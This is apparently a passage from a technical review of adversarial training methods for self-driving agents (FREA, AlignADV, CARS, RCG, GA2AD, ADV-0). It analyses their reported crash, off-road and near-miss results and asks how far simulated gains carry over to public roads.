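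Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, limit the attacker at every moment of the drive. They define a function h(s) that is positive when another car is dangerously close and negative otherwise. The quantity

V*(s) = min over policies of max over time of h(s_t)

describes the worst moment that the best possible driver would face after starting in state s. If V* is zero or less, at least one policy can stay safe. The states where this holds form the *largest feasible region*. FREA's attacker learns to pursue the victim only while the victim is inside this region. If an action takes the victim outside it, the training signal instead favours reducing the danger. *SaFeR* (2026) uses the same region to rule out unavoidable collisions.

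This approach would suit VCAT, because FREA's attacker, like VCAT's, learns with PPO and reacts to the victim. The region is hard to find, though, because driving one fixed victim shows only the situations that this victim can escape. Chen, Lei and colleagues therefore trained a network on drives by several different algorithms. Their boundary is still an estimate, and a capable attacker may find places where it is wrong.

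*ScenePilot* derives the limit from physics. Its feasibility score uses the distance each car needs to stop at maximum braking, assuming no reaction time, and the room available to swerve. The attacker looks for scenarios that the victim could physically escape but doesn't. Fine-tuning on these scenarios consistently reduced crash rates, according to the paper's abstract.

### How AlignADV selects its attacks

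AlignADV retrains the network that proposes the attacks. For each recorded traffic scene, this network suggests 32 paths for the attacking car, and the expert drives against each one. If the expert survives only some of them, the program pairs a path the expert survived with one the expert didn't, and trains the network to prefer the first. If the expert survives none, the program trains the network to prefer the paths on which the expert got further. ADV-0 also trains its network on pairs of paths, but to make its attacks more harmful.

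This retraining reduced unsolvable paths from 606 to 20. The attacks remained about as close, with the shortest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds both before and after. The published percentages imply about 15,360 paths in total, or 32 for each of the study's 480 scenes, so the count probably includes scenes that the network had trained on.

About 4% of the original paths were unsolvable, but the share is probably higher among the paths the program uses, because it picks the one most likely to hit the current victim. Mei and colleagues do not report that share. Removing the unsolvable paths may therefore matter more than you would expect from the 4% figure.

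AlignADV also predicts which scenarios the victim will fail. To characterize the victim's driving, a second network receives the actions it would take in 149 standard situations. The network combines these with the victim's intended actions and estimated values at 20 moments from an earlier drive through the scenario. If the predicted chance of success is p, the scenario gets a weight of 1 − p in the random draw. A scenario with a 20% chance of success is eight times as likely to be drawn as one with a 90% chance. In the tenth of cases where the network was most confident that the victim would fail, it was right 88.5% of the time.

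This rule works only if the scenarios are solvable. A scenario that nobody could survive has a predicted success rate near zero, so it would get the highest weight. The rule also gives more weight to scenarios the victim almost always fails than to those it sometimes survives, although the victim has more successes to learn from in the latter.

### Did solvable attacks reduce crashes?

Mei and colleagues trained TD3 agents on 382 recorded scenes in MetaDrive and tested them on 98 others. Plain adversarial training used CAT's attacks, with no check on whether the victim could escape:

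| Training method | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completion, normal traffic | Crash rate, under attack | Route completion, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic only | 18.65 ± 2.70% | 73.7 ± 2.0% | 40.31 ± 1.49% | 65.8 ± 1.1% |
| Plain adversarial training | 15.95 ± 1.30% | 75.7 ± 1.5% | 35.77 ± 1.95% | 67.7 ± 2.4% |
| Solvable attacks, random choice of scenario | 14.79 ± 2.57% | 77.8 ± 1.1% | 33.27 ± 1.34% | 70.1 ± 1.5% |
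| Full AlignADV | 11.80 ± 1.78% | 79.3 ± 1.5% | 31.37 ± 3.51% | 71.7 ± 1.9% |

The full method reduced crashes by 26% in normal traffic but by only 12% under attack, compared with plain adversarial training. The agents also completed more of their routes, so they didn't avoid crashes by driving less.

The margins appear to be standard deviations between training runs, but Mei and colleagues do not give the number of runs. The next table compares each fall in crash rate with the combined margin of the two methods:

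| Comparison | Fall in normal traffic | Combined margin | Fall under attack | Combined margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay to full AlignADV | 6.9 points | 3.2 | 8.9 points | 3.8 |
| Plain to solvable attacks | 1.2 points | 2.9 | 2.5 points | 2.4 |
| Solvable attacks to full AlignADV | 3.0 points | 3.1 | 1.9 points | 3.8 |
| Plain to full AlignADV | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 4.4 points | 4.0 |

Making the attacks solvable lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 points, much less than the spread between runs. Even with five runs for each method, that difference would be smaller than its standard error. Under attack, the crash rate fell by about as much as the combined margin. The evidence for the full method is better, especially in the comparison with replay, but it doesn't clearly separate the effect of solvability from the effect of the choice of scenarios.

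The results also don't show that plain attacks made the agent overcautious. It completed slightly more of its route than the agent trained on replay. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent that crashes less often usually gets further even if it drives more timidly. Still, there is no sign that CAT's unsolvable attacks were frequent enough to make the agent stop and wait. Overcaution was easier to see in Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, where the agent trained against rule-based attacks covered much less of its route.

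Mei and colleagues also report that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than plain adversarial training to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16% (564,274 steps compared with 950,002). This threshold favours AlignADV, because the plain method only just reached it, finishing at 15.95%. Under attack, AlignADV needed 30.9% fewer steps to get below 36%, a threshold the plain method also only just reached, finishing at 35.77%. The step counts exclude preparation, such as the expert's drives and the simulations used to train the predictor.

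### Who is responsible for the crash?

A crash may be physically avoidable even when it would be unreasonable to blame the victim. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 10 m/s could stop for an attacker 12 m ahead only if it braked within about 0.4 seconds. Even a careful human would probably crash, because a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react would hit the attacker.

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, judge crashes by this human standard. Their method, CARS, replays each crash with the attacker's path unchanged but replaces the victim with a model of a careful and competent driver. The crash counts against the driving system only if the careful driver would have avoided it. The main driver model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. It reacts in 0.75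 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s².

On recorded city traffic, the careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of the 408 crashes that CARS produced. It would have avoided 44.8% of the crashes from the generator SafeSim, 21.1% of those from a rule-based method inspired by CAT, and 7.3% of those from STRIVE. SafeSim's figure is imprecise because it appears to come from only 29 crashes. Still, the differences are large enough that two generators with similar crash rates could provide very different evidence about a driving system.

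Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on which model of a careful driver is used. Of the same CARS crashes, a Japanese model would have avoided 79.7%, and a model that keeps formally defined safe distances would have avoided 97.1%. All three models would have avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases, and none would have in 2.2%.

All three models can only brake, so they can classify a crash as unavoidable when changing lanes would have prevented it. This matters more on curved roads, and the share of crashes that the main model could have avoided fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. Xiao and colleagues prove that at least 88.7% of the crashes were avoidable, but only if the attacker's path stays fixed. A reactive attacker might have slowed down with the careful driver and hit it anyway.

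CARS tests driving systems but doesn't retrain them, so it provides no evidence that assigning blame for crashes more fairly leads to safer driving. The same replay could still be useful after VCAT's defence phase, to check whether a careful driver would also have had most of the victim's remaining crashes. If so, further training against that attacker would help less.

### Avoiding a crash by leaving the road

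A victim under attack can also avoid a collision by swerving off the road. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its method, "real-world crash grounding", selects attacks that resemble dangerous driving in ordinary traffic records and in surveillance videos of real accidents. The study used about 144 accident scenes and excluded unavoidable collisions.

RCG replaces the rule by which an existing generator picks its attacks. Stoler and colleagues added it to CAT and to SEAL, an earlier generator from their group whose attacker can adjust its driving during an episode. They also tested GOOSE, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, as VCAT does. The results are averages over two sets of unmodified traffic scenes and five sets of attacks:

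| Training method | Crash | Off-road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 39.0% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| GOOSE | 37.9% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| CAT | 28.5% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| CAT with RCG | 28.6% | 31.0% | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 31.3% | 28.9% | 39.8% |
| SEAL with RCG | 30.7% | 26.5% | 42.8% |

The crash, off-road and success rates in each row add up to 100%, so an agent can lower its crash rate by leaving the road more often, without succeeding more often. This explains most of CAT's apparent benefit. Compared with training without an attacker, training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 10.5 percentage points, but it raised the off-road rate by 9.8 points and the success rate by only 0.7. GOOSE did worse. Agents trained with it crashed almost as often as agents trained without an attacker, and left the road more often.

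Adding RCG left the crash rates almost unchanged but reduced departures from the road by 3.7 points for CAT and 2.4 points for SEAL. Stoler and colleagues suggest that more realistic attacks teach the agent to respond less violently. In one of their examples, the agent trained with SEAL overreacted to a merging car and hit another vehicle. In another, it turned left too widely and went off the road. The agent trained with RCG handled both situations. These two selected examples fit the lower off-road rates, but they can't show that hard swerving caused the whole difference.

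The reported 9.2% improvement in success is relative and amounts to about 3 percentage points. In ordinary traffic, adding RCG raised the success rate from 50.5% to 52.2% for CAT and from 54.5% to 55.5% for SEAL. Both gains are well within the spread across the four training runs. Every agent trained with an attacker, including those trained with RCG, left the road more often than the agent trained without one.

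### What to report with a crash rate

Reports of a crash rate should therefore include the route completion and off-road rates from the same episodes. Low route completion can mean that the victim stops and waits, as the rule-based controller did in the 2020 lane-change experiment. A high off-road rate means that the victim swerves off the road to escape danger.

Studies should also report speed or travel time, because neither figure measures how slowly a victim that stays on the road reaches its destination. Doreste and colleagues' retrained victim slowed from 30 m/s to 20 m/s on a highway, which makes a journey take 50% longer. Whether this is sensible depends on the traffic, so engineers also need to measure speed in ordinary episodes, where there is no attacker and slowing down for one only lengthens the journey.

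## Do fewer crashes in simulation mean fewer crashes on the road?

Fewer crashes in simulation are a good sign, but no published study appears to have measured how much of that improvement carries over to public roads. Some of the improvement may be lost because a real car brakes, steers and senses its surroundings differently from a simulated one. Real drivers also rarely behave like a trained attacker, and dangerous encounters are far less common on the road than in a test where every episode contains an attack.

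### The car and its sensors

A simulator gives the driving agent much of the information that a real car has to infer from its sensors. In ADV-0's experiments, the agent receives its own speed and heading, the direction of its route, and a scan of its surroundings from a simulated lidar with 30 beams and a range of 50 metres. A real car has to find other vehicles in noisy camera and lidar data, and it may miss one or detect it late.

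Small simulation errors matter most in close encounters, which attack training prepares the victim for. A simulated car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 8.3 m, so the victim could learn that starting to brake 10 m from an obstacle is safe. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s² and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, the same car needs 15.5 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at 6.6 m/s.

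Perception errors are also hard to train for. Liu and Feng note that misclassifying an object in one camera frame may do little harm, but several misclassifications in a row can be dangerous. In safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. An attacking vehicle cannot cause these errors if the victim reads other cars' positions directly from the simulator.

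Training against an adversary can help a policy transfer to physical hardware if the adversary simulates the hardware's imperfections. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) trained simulated cars to coordinate at a roundabout while an adversary altered the cars' observations and actions. The policy then reproduced its simulated behaviour in the University of Delaware's scaled-down model city. This is evidence that a policy can transfer to hardware, but the policy had learned to handle these disturbances, not a hostile driver.

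### Attackers and real drivers

VCAT's attacker keeps adjusting its driving to hit the victim, whereas a real driver who notices the danger usually brakes or swerves. A driver who doesn't notice may cause a crash, but won't chase the victim as it tries to escape. Training against an attacker may therefore prepare the victim for more dangerous driving than it will meet on the road. It may also teach the victim to brake for cars that would have given way.

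To measure how closely an attacker resembles real traffic, engineers need a model of how real drivers behave. Feng and colleagues built one from about 186 million data points of recorded highway driving. For a given arrangement of nearby cars, it gives the probability that a driver will change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right, or choose each of 31 levels of acceleration. They simulated about 20,000 km of traffic with the model, and the speeds and gaps between cars closely matched those in the recordings.

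Two standard rule-based traffic models did much worse in the same comparison. One was the intelligent driver model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the models were calibrated on data from Virginia and Shanghai, but the recordings came from Michigan. Still, it suggests that simulated traffic can differ from real traffic even without an attacker. VCAT's attacker probably differs more, because its objective has no term for how likely its moves are in real traffic.

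### How often attacks happen

Even if the attacker behaved exactly like a dangerous human driver, the benefit would depend on how often the car met one. Let c be the number of crashes per million kilometres in ordinary driving, λ the number of encounters with such a driver over the same distance, and p the share of those encounters that end in a crash. Then

crashes per million km = c + λp

Suppose that c is 2 and that attack training lowers p from 80% to 4%, a relative reduction of 95%:

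| Encounters per million km | Crashes per million km before | Crashes per million km after | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.40 | 76% |
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.04 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2.080 | 2.004 | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 2.0080 | 2.0004 | 0.4% |

Total crashes fall by the reduction under attack multiplied by the share of crashes that happen under attack. With one encounter every 10 million km, attacks cause 3.8% of crashes before training, so preventing 95% of those crashes lowers the total by 3.7%.

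Attack training can easily change the number of ordinary crashes by more than the 0.076 per million km it prevents under attack. A 3.8% rise in ordinary crashes would cancel that gain, just as a small loss in ordinary traffic could in the earlier example of mixed training episodes. If the training instead cut ordinary crashes by 10%, it would prevent another 0.2 per million km. A car that is ready for public roads has less room for such an improvement than Mei and colleagues' agents, which crashed often in ordinary traffic without attack training.

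The VCAT tests give no value for λ. Wei and colleagues make a related criticism of adversarial training in general, that continuous attacks don't reflect how rare real dangers are.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem with *importance sampling*, which gives each crash a weight. If real drivers cut in once in 10,000 similar situations and the test makes a car cut in once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted total estimates the crash rate in natural traffic. The method becomes exponentially less efficient as the number of altered variables grows, so Feng and colleagues alter only selected cars' moves at critical moments.

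The same correction would be difficult to apply to VCAT because its attacker chooses every action in the episode. If each of 20 actions were half as likely from a real driver as from the attacker, a crash at the end would get a weight of about one millionth. A few episodes with unusually large weights would dominate the estimate.

### The cost of counting rare crashes

Engineers could count crashes on the road instead of relying on these estimates, but they would need an enormous amount of driving. Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the *curse of rarity*. Dangerous events are rare, and driving involves so many variables, from weather to road layout, that most data contain very little information about those events. This makes it hard for an agent to learn from ordinary traffic and for engineers to measure whether the agent has improved.

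Human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the figure Liu and Feng use. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Some commentators want automated cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and showing that would take about 30 billion miles without a fatal crash.

Comparing two versions of the same car can take even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 2.080 to 2.004 crashes per million km in the table above, testers would need about 5.5 billion km with each version. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would take 55 years to drive that far. Detecting a fall from 2 crashes per million km to 1 with the same chance would take about 24 million km with each version.

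Feng and colleagues add that changing an automated car may require testing it all over again. A defence phase changes the driving policy, so crash-free miles driven before that phase are weak evidence of how safe the car is afterwards.

### A real car among virtual traffic

A cheaper test puts a real car on a closed track and simulates the traffic around it. *HIT Team Led by Prof. Yusheng Ci and Prof. Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress* (Liu, Ci and Xu, 2026) describes such a test of GA2AD, a method that a team led from Harbin Institute of Technology published in *Nature Communications*.

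Like VCAT, GA2AD treats the driving agent as a black box and trains a background vehicle to endanger it, but GA2AD also adapts the attack during training. A "hybrid risk field" estimates the risk to individual vehicles and in the scene as a whole. An activation function keeps the attack at a suitable intensity, and a switching module changes the difficulty of the scenarios as the agent improves. These adjustments are meant to prevent the instability that an attacker too strong for the agent can cause.

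In simulation, GA2AD reduced collisions by 69.31% in normal tests and 55.24% in adversarial tests. The university's account gives neither the crash rates behind these figures nor the baseline, so the first reduction could be from 20% to 6% or from 1% to 0.3%. The agents also drove more smoothly. The 95th percentile of *jerk*, which measures how abruptly acceleration changes, fell by 21% in normal tests and 42% in adversarial ones. Average speed fell only slightly, so the agents apparently didn't avoid crashes just by driving slowly.

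The team then tested a real car at a proving ground in Heihe, in northern China, by feeding virtual traffic into its perception system as it drove. The share of situations with a *time to collision* below two seconds rose from 0.60% to 34.97%. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The 58-fold increase shows that the virtual traffic was much more dangerous, which is useful for testing, but it does not show whether training made the car safer.

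The evidence about the trained car is more limited. Among the algorithms in the physical test, the DDPG policy trained with GA2AD had the fewest near-collisions and the most evasive manoeuvres. Liu, Ci and Xu reasonably present this as evidence that a physical car can run such a policy. However, they don't report a crash rate for the car or directly compare the DDPG policy with and without attack training. More evasive manoeuvres could mean that the car reacted better or that it needed to react more often.

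The test included the real car's braking, steering and control delays. It didn't show whether the sensors could detect a real attacking vehicle, because the traffic was simulated. It also didn't involve real drivers, or dangerous encounters as often as they happen on real roads.

In a second track result, University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that a vehicle's safety performance at the university's Mcity test facility improved by 90% after training on simulated near misses as well as crashes. The announcement doesn't define "safety performance", so the figure may not be a 90% reduction in crashes. It also doesn't mention a frozen attacker. The result supports Liu and Feng's earlier argument that an agent needs to learn from dangerous situations it escaped. Henry Liu, Mcity's director, says that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated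 testing, so they provide far more examples.

Liu also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one weakness but another appears later. Testing only for the original weakness would miss the new one.

### Dangerous scenes from recorded traffic

Another way to get closer to the road is to replace generated attacks with dangerous moments that really happened. The ADV-0 team searched 500 additional segments of Waymo's recorded traffic for four kinds of scene:

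- a time to collision below 0.4 seconds
- two road users passing through the same spot within a second of each other
- hard braking or abrupt changes in acceleration
- unusual patterns of movement

They then rebuilt the scenes in MetaDrive and let the trained agents drive through them. The agents had not trained on any of these scenes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives these averages over the four kinds:

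| Training method | Near misses, traffic reacts | Near misses, traffic follows recording | Time needing emergency braking, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, attacker updated | 63.5% | 61.0% | 33.7% |
| Heuristic attacker | 74.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| CAT | 83.0% | 75.4% | 44.8% |
| Recorded traffic only | 89.5% | 85.1% | 69.7% |

The last column measures near misses as the share of time in which the agent would have had to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision. Compared with training on recorded traffic, ADV-0 reduced near misses by 29% when the other cars reacted and by 28% when they followed the recording. In the full results, near misses fell in all four kinds of scene under both conditions.

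A near miss here is an episode without a collision in which the time to collision falls below one second or the gap falls below half a metre. The team reports no crash rates for these scenes. The agent trained on recorded traffic had near misses in 89.5% of episodes, so it could have crashed in at most 10.5%. The limit for ADV-0's agent is 36.5%. Near misses could have fallen because more of them became crashes, but that is unlikely, since ADV-0's agent needed emergency braking about half as often and its average shortest time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds with reacting traffic.

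Cars that follow a recording can distort the results in either direction. If the agent brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. A recorded car may also swerve around the place where the original vehicle was, which makes the scene easier for an agent that is somewhere else. In the other condition, the cars react according to IDM and a similar rule for changing lanes. These cars also have shortcomings, as Feng and colleagues' comparison suggests, but ADV-0 did best in both conditions, which is reassuring.

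The scenes come from real driving, but the test took place in a simulator. The scenes were also chosen because they were dangerous, so a 29% reduction in near misses in the test doesn't mean 29% fewer near misses per kilometre driven.

### A theoretical guarantee

The ADV-0 team also proves a lower bound on the victim's performance in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_adv − [√2 γV_max/(1 − γ)] √D

J_real and J_adv are the victim's expected returns in real traffic and under attack. V_max is the highest value a state can have, and D measures how far training has moved the attacker's path probabilities from those of the original forecasting network. The proof assumes that real traffic also stays close to that network's predictions.

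The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Suppose V_max is 50 and γ is 0.99, as in the experiments. The factor in square brackets is then about 7,000, and even a D of 0.01 subtracts 700 points, while the victims typically earn 40 to 50. To guarantee a real return within 5 points of the return under attack, D would have to be about 0.0000005, which would leave the attacker almost unchanged. The bound also applies to return, so it doesn't directly limit crashes.

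### Evidence from public roads

No on-road study from 2025 or 2026 appears to attribute a change in crash rate to this kind of training. Waymo reports large reductions in crashes compared with human drivers, but these reflect its whole system, including its sensors and choice of roads, so they don't show the effect of any one training method.

An operator could measure that effect by running two versions of its software on the same roads, with attack training as the only difference. Counting near misses instead of crashes would shorten the experiment. If near misses on the road were a thousand times as common as crashes, as they are in the Michigan simulations, and fell by the same proportion as crashes, the earlier example would require 5.5 million km of driving instead of 5.5 billion. The operator would first have to check that near misses and crashes fall together, because a car might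 learn to keep larger gaps in everyday traffic without getting better at escaping the rare encounters that end in a crash.
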